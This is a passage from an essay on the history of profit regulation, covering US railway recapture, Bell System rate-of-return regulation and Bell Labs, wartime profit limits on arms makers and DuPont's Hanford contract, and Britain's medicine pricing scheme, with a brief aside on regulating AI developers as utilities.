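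Brandeis was dissenting in a case about the St. Louis & O'Fallon, a coal railway with nine miles of main line. The commission had valued it at less than $1 million and ordered it to hand over half its excess for 1920 to 1923. The US Supreme Court canceled the order because the commission had not considered the cost of rebuilding the line at current prices. After nine years, the commission had to reconsider how it valued railways.

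In early 1931 the commission issued its first final order against a large railway, the Richmond, Fredericksburg & Potomac, which connected Washington with Richmond. According to figures published in Time, the commission valued the railway at $29.4 million for 1922 and $30.1 million for 1923, so it was allowed to earn $3.57 million over the two years. It had earned about $5.35 million, and the commission demanded half of the $1.78 million excess, $891,696.84. Six of the largest railways in the East jointly owned the line, and they were ready to fight the order in court. By then the commission had asked Congress to repeal the clause, which it found hard to administer and of no benefit.

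### Did recapture change the railways?

The industry as a whole never reached the limit. The large railways earned $1.252 billion in 1929, before paying interest on their debts. The commission valued them at $21.7 billion at the end of 1930, according to Time, so their return was about 5.8 percent. By 1932 their earnings had fallen to $326 million, or about 1.5 percent of the same value. Only the most profitable railways had an excess to share, and they put their effort into hiring lawyers and valuation experts.

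Railways became more efficient while the recapture clause was in force. The Interstate Commerce Commission (1933) reported that locomotives burned about 160 pounds of fuel to move 1,000 tons of train one mile in the early 1920s, and 121 pounds in 1930. Freight trains also moved about a third more goods per hour. But railways earning less than 6 percent had good reasons to economize even without the clause, because they kept everything they saved on fuel and were losing customers to trucks and boats. If the clause discouraged efficiency, railways earning more than 6 percent would probably have improved more slowly than the rest. The commission's figures combine the two groups, so they don't show whether the clause had any effect.

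The commission had more influence over the railways' development through its other powers. The Act of 1920 let it order railways to install automatic train-control equipment, and no railway could build a new line without its approval. In 1925 it began to consider a $205 million line across Pennsylvania that would have shortened the route between the Delaware River and Pittsburgh by 74 miles. Investors were willing to pay for the line, but the commission refused permission in 1932 because it expected too little traffic.

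Congress ended recapture in June 1933. The *Emergency Railroad Transportation Act, 1933* canceled every sum that railways still owed under the clause, stopped the pending cases, and ordered the Treasury to divide the money in the commission's fund among the railways that had paid into it.

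## The Bell System: a regulated return and the laboratory it paid for

Congress gave up recapturing railway profits in 1933, but American regulators went on limiting the profits of telephone companies for another half century. The Bell System, which dominated the industry, ran the laboratory where the transistor was invented. Bell is the most promising case for the idea that limiting profits can improve a technology. It is also a natural precedent for proposals to regulate AI developers as utilities.

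The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) headed the Bell System. It controlled local telephone companies in nearly every state and owned the main long-distance network and a manufacturer, Western Electric. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs). *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that AT&T controlled 85 percent of the country's local telephone facilities and 98 percent of its long-distance facilities in 1956. Western Electric made more than 90 percent of the equipment.

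### How regulators set telephone prices

State commissions regulated local calls. From 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated calls between states. Both used rate-of-return regulation, which works by a simple formula:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (permitted return × rate base)

The *rate base* is the capital invested in the business, minus wear and tear. Operating costs include wages, repairs, taxes and an allowance for the year's wear and tear.

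The two sides could dispute every term in the formula. In 1923 the Illinois commission valued Illinois Bell's Chicago property at $96 million. It calculated that existing prices would return 9 percent and ordered cuts meant to reduce this to 7.5 percent. A federal court blocked the cuts because it thought the property was worth at least $125 million and that the new prices would return less than 5.5 percent. By the time the US Supreme Court ruled in 1930, the company had collected more than $11 million that it might have to refund. As with the railways, nobody could tell whether the company had exceeded its limit without first agreeing on what its property was worth.

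The US Supreme Court sent the case back, partly because the lower court had not looked closely enough at what Illinois Bell paid its affiliates. Illinois Bell paid AT&T 4.5 percent of its revenue for telephone instruments and for engineering, financial and other services, and it bought much of its equipment from Western Electric. These payments raised Illinois Bell's costs and its customers' bills, but they were income for AT&T, which owned 99 percent of Illinois Bell. A commission could hold the local company to 7.5 percent while AT&T earned more elsewhere. The problem lasted for decades. When the FCC (1971) examined Bell's interstate prices, it planned one inquiry into the fair return and another into Western Electric's prices and profits.

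### How research reached the telephone bill

Customers paid for much of Bell Labs' research through the same kind of agreement between AT&T and its local companies. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) describes how this worked. Until October 1974, each local company paid AT&T 1 percent of its revenue for research and other services. After that, AT&T billed the companies for what the services cost, plus a return on the capital it used to provide them. In the year to April 1976, Bell Labs charged AT&T $218 million for research and early development. The share of Pacific Telephone, Bell's company in California, was about $20 million. Western Electric paid separately for the design of particular products.

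Suppose a local company is allowed revenue of $380 million, to cover costs of $300 million and a profit of $80 million. If its bill for research rises by $5 million, its allowed revenue rises to $385 million and its profit is still $80 million. The research costs the owners nothing, and customers can't avoid paying for it by switching to another telephone company. Alchian and Kessel expected a profit limit to have this effect on spending, though they had handsome offices in mind rather than a laboratory.

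The laboratory also cost each customer little. In 1977 Pacific's payments to AT&T for all these services made up about 2 percent of its operating expenses. Roughly 40 percent of such payments went to Bell Labs, so research accounted for less than 1 percent of Pacific's operating expenses.

The owners did bear some risk. Regulators changed prices only from time to time, so any rise in research costs between reviews came out of profit at first. A regulator could also refuse to count the research as a cost of telephone service. Staff of the California Public Utilities Commission argued that $154 million of the $218 million would lead to products for Western Electric to sell, and that its competitors had no captive customers to pay for their research. The commission decided that basic and applied research was as likely to help Western Electric as the telephone network, and let Pacific charge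 its customers for half. It had no power to stop Pacific from paying AT&T the other half.

Some of the work the commission reviewed was plainly about telephones, such as getting water out of underground cables. Other projects were closer to pure science, and the transistor had come from research of this kind. Hoddeson traces the group that invented it to technical problems in the telephone network. One of its members, John Bardeen, suggested that electrons trapped on the surface of a semiconductor were blocking electric fields from entering it. He and Walter Brattain studied these electrons for more than a year before the chance discovery, in November 1947, that led to the first transistor. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, a letter to Physics Today, credits AT&T's regulated monopoly with giving them the freedom to do this. *Innovation's Golden Triangle* (2016) likewise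 argues that Bell built its scientific strength by taking advantage of how regulators set its prices.

It is harder to separate the effect of the profit limit from that of the monopoly. An unregulated monopoly would also have had captive customers, and larger profits to spend on research. General Electric, whose return was not regulated, ran a laboratory whose work won a Nobel Prize in 1932. The limit gave Bell less reason to cut research, since regulators would eventually pass any saving on to customers. Bell's spending fits this explanation. Watzinger and colleagues report that research and development stayed at 2 to 3 percent of Bell's revenue from 1966 to 1982, and that Bell Labs grew from 6,000 employees in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. But there was no unregulated Bell to compare it with, and military work also paid for some of the growth.

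### The incentive to own too much

Under the formula, a company recovers what it spends on research without earning a profit on it, but it earns a profit every year on its capital. Averch and Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that this gives a regulated monopoly a reason to use more capital than it needs. They applied their theory to the American telephone and telegraph industry.

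Suppose a telephone company can provide the same service with either of two networks, one of which needs more equipment and fewer workers. Investors could earn 8 percent elsewhere, and the regulator lets the company earn 10 percent.

| | Lean network | Capital-heavy network |
|---|---|---|
| Capital invested | $200 million | $400 million |
| Yearly operating costs | $60 million | $48 million |
| Yearly cost of capital, at 8 percent | $16 million | $32 million |
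| Total yearly cost | $76 million | $80 million |
| Revenue the regulator allows | $80 million | $88 million |
| Owners' gain above the cost of capital | $4 million | $8 million |

The capital-heavy network costs $4 million more a year, but it doubles the owners' gain, and customers pay the difference. An unregulated monopoly would choose the lean network because it could keep the $4 million it saved.

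The general result takes a few lines of algebra. Let *R* be the firm's revenue, *K* its capital, *L* the labor it hires and *w* the wage. The cost of capital is *r*, and the permitted return is *s*, which is higher than *r*. The firm wants to make *R* − *wL* − *rK* as large as possible, but the regulator requires that

*R* − *wL* ≤ *sK*.

When this limit is binding, the firm in effect maximizes

*R* − *wL* − *rK* − λ(*R* − *wL* − *sK*),

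where λ is the amount the owners would gain if the regulator let the firm earn one more dollar. It lies between 0 and 1. At the best choice of *K*, a small change in capital makes no difference to this expression. If MRP is the marginal revenue product of capital, meaning the extra revenue from the last dollar of it, then

(1 − λ)MRP − *r* + λ*s* = 0,

which we can rearrange as

MRP = *r* − λ(*s* − *r*)/(1 − λ).

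Since *s* is higher than *r*, the last dollar of capital brings in less than it costs. If *r* is 8 percent, *s* is 10 percent and λ is 0.5, it brings in 6 cents a year and costs 8. The owners accept the loss because that dollar raises the profit they may collect from everything else. By the same calculation, the firm hires workers only until the last one brings in as much as they cost, so it uses too much capital for the amount of labor it employs.

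The incentive disappears if the permitted return is so high that the firm never reaches it. If the permitted return equals the cost of capital, the owners gain nothing from either network in the table, so they have no reason to waste capital or save it.

Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated firm may want to enter another regulated market at a loss. Suppose the telephone company invests $100 million in a telegraph service that earns 5 percent, $3 million a year less than the capital costs. If the regulator looks at the two businesses together and allows the company to earn another $10 million a year, it gets $5 million from the telegraph and $5 million by raising telephone prices. Its owners come out $2 million ahead. A more efficient telegraph company with no telephone customers might not survive the competition.

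Economists tested the theory on American electric utilities in the 1970s, with mixed results. Léon Courville and Robert Spann each found in 1974 that utilities used too much capital, and a year later H. Craig Petersen found that tighter regulation raised costs. William Boyes found no such effect in 1976. These economists had to estimate how much capital an efficient utility would have used, and their estimates depended on how easily they assumed equipment could replace fuel and labor. More recently, Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis found that since the 1980s, regulators had reduced utilities' permitted returns by much less than the cost of capital had fallen. Utilities with more generous returns also acquired more capital, as the theory predicts.

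If the theory holds for telephones, the regulated return should have affected the direction of research as well as the number of cables. An invention that let Bell serve the same customers with $100 million less capital would have cost its owners $2 million a year at the returns in the example. Bell Labs still worked on such inventions. The California commission's list of projects included devices that let several telephone lines share a pair of wires. Bell had to meet growing demand, so it may have cared more about getting enough equipment than about accumulating extra, and its engineers may have wanted a better network.

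### Opening the patents, then breaking up the company

The best-measured effects on invention came from antitrust cases. In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing them of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied for AT&T. In January 1956 the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, but the Bell System had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

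Watzinger and colleagues measured how much other inventors built on the Bell patents by counting how often later patents cited them. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with about 70,000 patents belonging to others. They matched each Bell patent to others from the same year and technical field with the same number of citations before the lawsuit. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 percent more often than they would have without the decree, which comes to about 1,000 extra citations if the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents. The increase began a year before the decree, but Bell had already offered the licenses in 1954.

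Citations of the Bell patents by small, young companies and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, and those by everyone else rose by about 6 percent. Three large companies that already exchanged patents with Bell, including General Electric, were excluded from the free licenses. Neither they nor a fourth company with a similar arrangement cited the Bell patents more than before. If the patents had become more useful in 1955 for some other reason, these companies should have cited them more too. The study values the extra inventions at up to $5.7 billion in today's dollars, but this assumes that none would have existed without the decree.

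Almost all of the increase came from outside telecommunications, and the published version of the study found the same pattern (Watzinger et al., 2020). Other companies could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but they still had almost no one to sell telephones to, because Bell's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

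Regulators limited Bell's profits before and after 1956, so the free licenses, not the profit limit, caused the 17 percent increase. The limit may help explain why Bell kept doing research after it lost its royalties, which had been 1 to 6 percent of a licensed product's price. Under the billing method that AT&T adopted in 1974, patent royalties reduced what the local companies owed AT&T for research. If regulators treated royalties similarly in 1956, losing them would have cost telephone customers more than it cost AT&T's owners.

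The decree's ban on other businesses did shift Bell's own research toward telecommunications. It also kept Bell from selling transistors to the new electronics industry. Bell was already teaching other companies to make them in 1952, four years before the decree but three years after the lawsuit began. The Computer History Museum's *1952* describes the meetings and patent licenses Bell used. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, thought the lawsuit had allowed an independent semiconductor industry to get started.

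The government sued again in 1974, and this time it broke up the system. From January 1984, the local telephone companies were independent of AT&T and could buy equipment from anyone. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in Bell's fields with patents in similar fields where Bell had not been active. It estimates that the breakup increased American patenting in Bell's fields by 19 percent, with a plausible range of 7 to 31 percent. Patents from Bell's successor companies fell by about 24 percent, but the number of their most important inventions didn't fall. The system that supported the laboratory's remarkable work had also prevented a good deal of work by others.

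The profit limit may have contributed to that exclusion. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that tight control of local prices could have encouraged Bell to keep competitors out of less regulated businesses, where it could earn more. William Baxter, who led the government's case, believed that regulated companies had a motive to monopolize that ordinary companies lacked. Watzinger and Schnitzer consider this debatable, because the FCC was supposed to prevent such behavior.

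### Answering machines, attachments and mobile telephones

Bell also kept some of its own inventions from customers. In 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built an answering machine that recorded messages on magnetized steel tape. AT&T did not offer it to the public because its managers worried that people would stop using the telephone for confidential conversations if they thought somebody might be recording them. They could withhold it because no other company could connect an answering machine to Bell's lines without permission. The monopoly explains this decision better than the profit limit does, although a company that cannot keep extra profit also has less reason to risk a new product.

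Bell's rules against outside devices extended even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup with no electrical parts that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear. The FCC sided with Bell, but in 1956 a federal appeals court ruled that customers could use such a device if it did no harm to the public. The FCC made a broader ruling in 1968, in a case about the Carterfone, which connected two-way radios to the telephone network. It decided that Bell could not ban outside equipment unless the equipment would harm the network.

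Bell's regulated return gave it a reason to exclude some devices but not others. Bell owned the telephones it rented to customers, and they counted toward its rate base, the investment on which regulators let it earn a return. A customer who bought a telephone elsewhere therefore reduced the profit Bell could earn. But Bell fought the Hush-A-Phone just as hard, even though it replaced nothing Bell owned. Bell said it was protecting the quality of the network, and it plainly also wanted to control what people connected to it. An unregulated monopoly might have done the same, but it would have had no regulator-approved rule to cite.

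The most expensive delay was in mobile telephones. In 1947, engineers at Bell Labs proposed the cellular system, in which many low-powered transmitters each cover a small area and can reuse the same frequencies. Bell could not build it without permission from the FCC, which controlled the radio spectrum and reserved much of the suitable part for television. Commercial service did not begin in the United States until October 1983. By an estimate from the 1990s, the regulatory delay cost consumers close to $100 billion, including more than $25 billion in a single year.

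Cellular telephones would not have been practical in 1947, because the electronics for passing a moving caller from one transmitter to the next did not exist. The profit limit probably did not cause the later delay. A cellular network needs a lot of capital, which a company with a regulated return should be eager to invest, and Bell repeatedly asked the FCC for the frequencies. The FCC held back the technology through its control of the airwaves, which it would have had even without a limit on Bell's profits.

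### From limiting returns to limiting prices

In the early 1980s Britain was preparing to sell its state telephone company, British Telecom, and the government wanted to avoid the American system of regulating returns. Littlechild (1983), in *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability*, recommended a price cap instead. Under his formula, RPI − X, the company could raise its prices each year by the rate of retail price inflation minus a fixed number X. If inflation was 5 percent and X was 3, prices could rise by 2 percent. Unlike a company with a regulated return, it would earn nothing extra just for owning more equipment.

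The difficulty was choosing X. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament objected that the formula assumed British Telecom was already efficient and that equipment would not become much cheaper. If either assumption was wrong, the company could make large profits without doing anything unusual. Regulators can correct this by setting a stricter cap at the next review, but if they base it on profits, a price cap begins to work like a profit limit.

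Stephen Littlechild faced this problem himself when he became Britain's electricity regulator. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* (Littlechild, 2024), he recalls resetting the price caps of 14 electricity distribution companies between 1993 and 1995. He proposed larger price cuts than any before, but the press still complained that he should have removed excess profits sooner. British telephone regulators also came to use methods that resembled rate-of-return regulation, according to *The Role of Costing as a Ratemaking Tool*. Beesley and Littlechild (1989) nevertheless saw a real difference between price caps and rate-of-return regulation, because a price cap leaves the regulator and the company more room to bargain.

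Price caps also change which research is worth paying for. If the regulator reviews prices every five years, a project that cuts costs next year gives the owners about four years of savings. A project that takes ten years to produce results may give them nothing, because the regulator could pass the savings on to customers soon after they begin. Under rate-of-return regulation, customers would have paid for both projects. A price cap encourages cheap, quick improvements to service but gives much less support to the kind of research that led to the transistor.

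The FCC moved AT&T to price caps in 1989 and the largest local companies in 1991. States changed their rules at different times, so economists could compare them. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* found that Indiana's telephone company created new services at three times the old rate after the state abandoned rate-of-return regulation, and that approval delays almost disappeared. The study estimates that the company would have introduced 12 times as many services if the state had used the new rules throughout. But the reform changed the approval process as well as the profit rules, so we can't attribute all of the earlier delays to the profit limit.

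Shane Greenstein, Susan McMaster and Pablo Spiller found in 1995 that local companies installed more modern equipment, such as fiber-optic cable, in states with price caps. Chunrong Ai and David Sappington also found faster modernization under price caps from 1986 to 1999, but little consistent difference in total investment. Companies under price caps seem to have spent about as much as the others but bought newer technology. Some of the difference may reflect which states chose to change their rules. Still, this is better evidence of steering than anything in the railways' history, and the apparent steering came from loosening a profit limit.

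## Weapons makers: profit limits before and during the Second World War

Bell's customers had no other telephone company to turn to. A government that buys weapons may need the manufacturers more than they need its orders. In the summer of 1940, American aircraft manufacturers were allowed profits of up to 8 percent but delayed signing contracts. Two years later DuPont, a chemical company, agreed to build and run a huge plutonium plant for a fee of one dollar.

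### Ten percent of the price

The Vinson-Trammell Act (U.S. Congress, 1934) authorized new warships and naval aircraft and required their builders to pay the Treasury any profit above 10 percent of the contract price. The rule also covered subcontracts worth more than $10,000.

Because the limit was a percentage of the price, a shipyard with a $5 million contract could keep $500,000 in profit however much it had invested. If a yard at the limit found a way to save $200,000, the Treasury got the money. But if the yard let its costs rise, it could ask for a higher price on the next ship and keep 10 percent of that. *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War*, by two Navy lawyers, Hensel and McClung, compared this with the cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contracts of the First World War, in which the government paid all of a company's costs and added a percentage, so a company could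 raise its profit by spending more.

Congress changed the limit several times. From 1936, companies could offset a loss on one contract against the profit on another. In 1939 Congress extended the limit to Army aircraft and raised it to 12 percent for all military aircraft. On June 28, 1940, days after the fall of France, it lowered the limit to 8 percent for both ships and aircraft.

The Treasury collected little under the Act. By August 1942 it had assessed about $7.45 million on Navy contracts, according to Hensel and McClung, who judged the Act a failure even in peacetime. In 1936 a Senate committee had complained that auditors could not tell how much of a company's general overhead should be charged to a Navy ship.

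### Thirty-three planes

In June 1940 Congress gave the Army about $400 million for more than 4,000 aircraft. Almost seven weeks later, the Army had signed contracts for 33. Secretary of War Henry Stimson gave these figures in his August testimony, printed in the Senate Finance Committee and House Ways and Means Committee's *Excess Profits Taxation, 1940* (1940).

The Navy had similar trouble. Six subcontractors refused to make parts for $10 million worth of guns if their profit was limited to 8 percent. One aircraft company had made its bid when the limit was 12 percent, and its subcontractors refused the work after Congress cut the limit to 8. Small companies also disliked keeping the separate records that the Act required. William Knudsen, who led the government's negotiations with manufacturers, told the two committees that the bookkeeping was the most important part of the problem for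 subcontractors, "because nobody ever got any money back from them".

Stimson was more concerned about the new factories. If the emergency ended in three or four years, a manufacturer might own a plant that nobody needed, and the tax rules could make the loss worse. Suppose a company builds a $10 million plant that earns $3 million a year for five years and is then worthless. The company has made a profit of $5 million before tax. If it must spread the cost of the plant over 20 years, it can deduct only $500,000 a year, so it pays tax on $12.5 million. At a tax rate of 50 percent, it owes $6.25 million and loses $1.25 million overall, unless it can deduct the rest of the cost later. If it can deduct the whole cost over five years, it pays $2.5 million in tax and keeps $2.5 million.

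On October 8, 1940, Congress let companies write off approved defense plants over five years and suspended the percentage limits on most contracts. It also introduced an excess-profits tax on corporations in general, with a rate that reached 90 percent by 1942. At that rate the tax could take far more than the old Vinson-Trammell limit had. It was also harder to avoid, because it applied to profits from every customer, whereas a company could escape the old limit by selling to civilians or to the British.

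### Were the manufacturers afraid, or bargaining?

Stimson told Congress he had seen no sign that industry was holding back, but Hensel and McClung thought the limits had made manufacturers reluctant and had delayed the program. The economic historian Robert Higgs, in an essay for the Future of Freedom Foundation, argues that companies became willing suppliers after mid-1940 because the government made the work "less risky and more rewarding" by negotiating contracts with them and often paying all their costs.

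Others thought the companies were using a strong bargaining position. Wayne Biddle, a historian of the aircraft industry, notes in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *How America Eagerly Built Her Arsenal* that aircraft companies had survived the 1920s and 1930s on small but profitable military contracts. In August 1940 the New Zealand newspaper Dominion reported in *Limit on Profits Disliked* that the American services had been unable to place orders for 5,725 aircraft. Navy chiefs had testified that manufacturers preferred to deal with the British, who set no profit limit. According to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*, the British had also paid for some new plant, and many aircraft makers wanted the United States to do the same.

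Arms makers had won such a standoff before. In 1897 Congress refused to pay more than $300 a ton for ships' armor, after the Navy had been paying up to $671, and the manufacturers refused to sell for that little. Congress raised its offer to $400 during the war with Spain, then lowered it again in 1899, and the manufacturers refused again. In 1900 Congress let the Navy pay whatever the secretary thought reasonable. It also set aside $4 million for a government armor factory in case the companies asked too much, but the Navy never built it.

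A company with plenty of British orders could honestly worry about being left with an idle factory and also have the bargaining power to make someone else pay for it. But the 8 percent limit seems not to have been the main obstacle to aircraft production, which should otherwise have picked up soon after Congress suspended it. Around the end of the year, *Time* still found the industry in "an obvious mess", with deliveries so slow that it would need more than five years to fill its orders. Some of the delay had nothing to do with profit. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes prewar plans whose estimates were too modest to be of much use for the expansion.

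Later profits also suggest that 8 percent was not far below what most companies would have earned anyway. A congressional survey reported in Time's *U.S. At War* found that Navy contractors made $288 million on $3.9 billion of contracts between January 1940 and November 1941. That is about 7.4 percent of the price, slightly less than the suspended limit would have allowed. However, the companies supplied the figures themselves, fewer than half of those questioned had replied, and some profits were much larger than the average.

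Private investors still left most new factories to the government, which financed 71 percent of wartime capacity for making aircraft and their engines, according to figures cited by the Independent Institute. The risk of building the plants therefore seems to have mattered more than the level of the profit limit, although the sudden cut from 12 to 8 percent clearly disrupted negotiations.

### One dollar for a plutonium plant

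In the fall of 1942, General Leslie Groves asked DuPont to produce plutonium for the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. A government memorandum in the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* describes the company as extremely reluctant. DuPont was still hesitating in November, when Groves told its managers that the president wanted the work to go ahead and that success could affect the outcome of the war. Crawford Greenewalt, later DuPont's president, recalled that it then became "a question of patriotic duty", according to the Nuclear Museum.

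DuPont began work under a letter of intent dated December 1, 1942, which a *cost-plus-fixed-fee contract* later replaced. Under such a contract, the buyer pays the company's approved costs plus a fee agreed in advance. If the fee is $5 million on a project expected to cost $100 million, the company still gets $5 million when the cost rises to $120 million. A fee of 5 percent of cost would have risen to $6 million. The fixed fee removes the reward for overspending but doesn't reward saving money.

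DuPont's fixed fee was one dollar. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, reports that the company also gave up any patents from the work and promised to leave the atomic weapons business after the war. In return, the government agreed to cover any losses or liabilities. A presidential directive led the Manhattan Project to write similar patent terms into its other contracts, according to the Manhattan District's *MDH B1V13 General Patents*.

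Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" because of its munitions profits in the First World War, and in 1934 a Senate committee led by Gerald Nye publicly questioned its executives about them. Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records* attributes the company's refusal of profit to fear of renewed accusations. But DuPont still wanted protection from loss. In a memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, Groves recalled that President Roosevelt personally initialed his approval for the government to take responsibility for the unusual hazards. The planners had in mind the workers who painted watch dials with radium during the First World War and later fell ill.

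The lack of profit did not slow the work. The day after DuPont received its letter of intent, physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. By September 1944 DuPont had the first large reactor running at Hanford, in Washington State, and in February 1945 plutonium from the site reached the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The plant cost $350 million, according to *Time*, and included three reactors, a fuel factory and two chemical plants. The National Park Service's *About Hanford* reports that the site covered about 600 square miles and that the construction camp housed 50,000 people at its peak.

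DuPont could also design the reactor cautiously because, unlike a company working for a fixed price, it did not have to pay for extra capacity itself. The physicists had planned a reactor with about 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont's engineers made room for 2,004 as a safety margin. When the first reactor started, a by-product absorbed so many neutrons that the reactor shut down within hours. It reached full power only after the operators loaded the extra tubes.

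### Why eight percent was too little and a dollar was enough

An aircraft manufacturer in 1940 had to risk its own money on a factory whose customer might stop buying. DuPont put up almost no capital, so its shareholders needed almost no return to accept the project. They gave up the profit its engineers could have earned on other work, but the government paid those engineers' salaries. The cases differ much less in who chose the product, because the government did so in both.

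A buyer that pays all the costs can therefore direct a technology without offering the developer a profit. But the buyer's priorities determine what the developer is careful about. The government wanted plutonium quickly, and it paid for extra fuel tubes that made the reactor more likely to work. It also accepted storing Hanford's radioactive waste in underground tanks, and some of the tanks later leaked. DuPont's owners would have earned the same whatever the quality of the tanks.

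### Taking profits back

Most wartime contractors did expect a profit. From April 28, 1942, the Renegotiation Act let officials limit it by reopening a contract, lowering its price and recovering what they considered excessive profit, as Boyd explains in *Administrative Machinery and Procedures for Renegotiation*. This avoided some of the difficulty of setting a profit percentage in advance, when nobody knew what a new weapon would cost to make.

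In *Harry J. Defoe — testimony*, the Michigan shipbuilder described the government's demands on his company. The company built 33 ships in 1942 at a cost of $15.3 million and made a profit of $5.1 million, or 33 percent of cost. Officials wanted $2.5 million back, which would have left a profit of about 17 percent. Taxes would have taken most of that money anyway, so the owners would have lost much less. At a tax rate of 80 percent, the refund would have cost them $500,000. Over the whole war, the government recovered roughly $10 billion through such refunds, before allowing for taxes.

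Contractors objected that the process could punish success. The historian Mark Wilson's *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010) opens with James Lincoln, the owner of a welding equipment company, who already opposed the process when he met Navy officials in 1943. Congress later told officials to consider a contractor's efficiency and the risks it had taken.

Renegotiation could also reduce the reward for earlier development. In *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry*, the Aerospace Industries Association complained that Boeing had developed the Flying Fortress bomber with its own capital, yet its 1942 profit margin after taxes and renegotiation was much smaller than General Motors's. The association was arguing on behalf of its members, but a company that expected such treatment would have been less willing to pay to develop the next bomber.

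### Did the war supply the motive?

The war may explain DuPont's decision better than the contract does. The United States was at peace when manufacturers balked in 1940 and had been at war for almost a year when DuPont agreed to work for a dollar. But companies still cared about money during the war, as Defoe's 33 percent shows, and even DuPont insisted on full protection against loss.

DuPont accepted the same terms in 1950, when the government wanted a plant to make materials for the hydrogen bomb. American troops were fighting in Korea, but the country was not fully mobilized. In Time's *How to Make a Buck*, Greenewalt said that DuPont had not wanted the job and took it only after the government assured the company that the work was vital. The Savannah River plant, in South Carolina, had five reactors running by 1955. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), DuPont ran the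 plant for its expenses plus a dollar a year until March 31, 1989, almost 36 years after the fighting in Korea ended.

DuPont could do this because it had a profitable chemical business and the government paid for the plant. The company lent its engineers out of patriotism and a fear of bad publicity, but it was asked for much less than investors would be if they had to pay for the reactors.

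## Drug makers and health insurers: the best measured profit limits

Drug companies, unlike DuPont in its plutonium work, usually pay for their own research and recover the money from the few medicines that succeed. A buyer that limits their profits may therefore get fewer new medicines. The British government has had to weigh this risk since 1957, when it made the first of a series of voluntary agreements with the industry about the branded medicines it buys for the National Health Service (NHS).

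### Britain's permitted return

According to the industry's trade association, the ABPI, an inquiry led by Lord Sainsbury in the 1960s established the method. Officials identified the capital a company used to supply the NHS, decided which of its costs to accept, and limited its return on that capital. The Department of Health's *Pharmaceutical Price Regulation Scheme* (2006) reports that the target by then was a return of 21 percent a year, and that a company could exceed its target by 40 percent before it had to repay anything. A company with £100 million of capital had a target profit of £21 million and could keep up to £29.4 million. If it made £35 million, it had to repay the other £5.6 million or cut its prices.

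A return of 21 percent is more than double the 10 percent that Parliament had allowed Victorian gas companies, but the ABPI's guide, *Understanding the 2014 Pharmaceutical Price Regulation Scheme*, explains that it was in line with other industries that do a lot of research. The 21 percent also applied only to the book value of a company's assets, which usually leaves out most of the value of its own discoveries.

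The agreements counted research spending as a cost, up to a ceiling. Under the 1999 agreement, a company could deduct research spending of up to 20 percent of its NHS sales, plus 0.25 percent for each of up to 12 patented drugs, for a maximum of 23 percent. The 2005 agreement raised the maximum to 28 percent and added an allowance for new children's medicines. A company with NHS sales of £200 million could then deduct up to £56 million, including £2 million for each of up to three children's medicines that it launched that year.

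When a company had reached its profit limit, research within the allowance cost its owners nothing, as at Bell Labs, because each extra £1 million of research reduced the company's repayment by £1 million. Research beyond the allowance did not reduce the repayment, and many companies had probably used up the allowance already. In 2003, companies assessed on their capital reported research costs equal to 26 percent of their NHS sales, and the Department of Health accepted about 22 percent, close to the maximum.

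The agreements also let companies set the price of a genuinely new medicine. Companies chose which drugs to develop, and officials reviewed the combined profit afterwards.

### A limit that few companies reached

Officials and companies disagreed about how much profit the companies made. For 2003, the companies assessed on capital reported a combined loss of £477 million. The department rejected almost £1 billion of their costs, including more than half of their spending on sales promotion, and concluded that they had made a profit of £506 million. That was a return of 19.7 percent, slightly below the target and far below the 29.4 percent at which repayments began.

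Part of the difficulty was that British subsidiaries bought medicines from affiliates abroad. If the affiliates charged a high internal price, profit moved out of Britain, much as Western Electric's prices had moved profit from local telephone companies to AT&T. *The Pharmaceutical Price Regulation Scheme* (Lee, 2012) describes the agreed solution. If the company could not break down an internal price of £100, officials treated £59 as the cost of making the medicine, £21 as research and £20 as profit. They also added that £20 to the company's permitted profit, so a high assessed profit did not necessarily lead to a repayment.

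Some companies did exceed the limit. According to Hansard, 38 companies made 102 repayments between October 1986 and December 1991, totalling £61.4 million, or about £12 million a year. A general price cut saved the NHS much more. The 1999 agreement required companies to cut their prices by 4.5 percent, whatever their profits, which saved about £250 million a year.

In 2007 the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority, found that the profit limit did not constrain most companies. Keyworth and Yarrow (2007), in *Review of the Office of Fair Trading's Market Study*, summarize its reasoning. The authority thought that profit regulation was poorly suited to an innovative industry, and that neither the profit limit nor the price cuts made prices reflect how much a medicine helped patients. A company could earn the same permitted profit from a major advance as from a slightly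 altered version of an old drug. The authority recommended paying for medicines according to their clinical value, which it expected to direct investment toward areas where patients most needed new treatments.

Keyworth and Yarrow's review criticized the authority for working largely in private. The industry association paid for about half of the review, but the department's own figures support the finding that the limit rarely mattered. In *The Pharmaceutical Price Regulation Scheme*, published in the medical journal BMJ, Collier (2007) reported that people had welcomed the proposals for a new pricing system.

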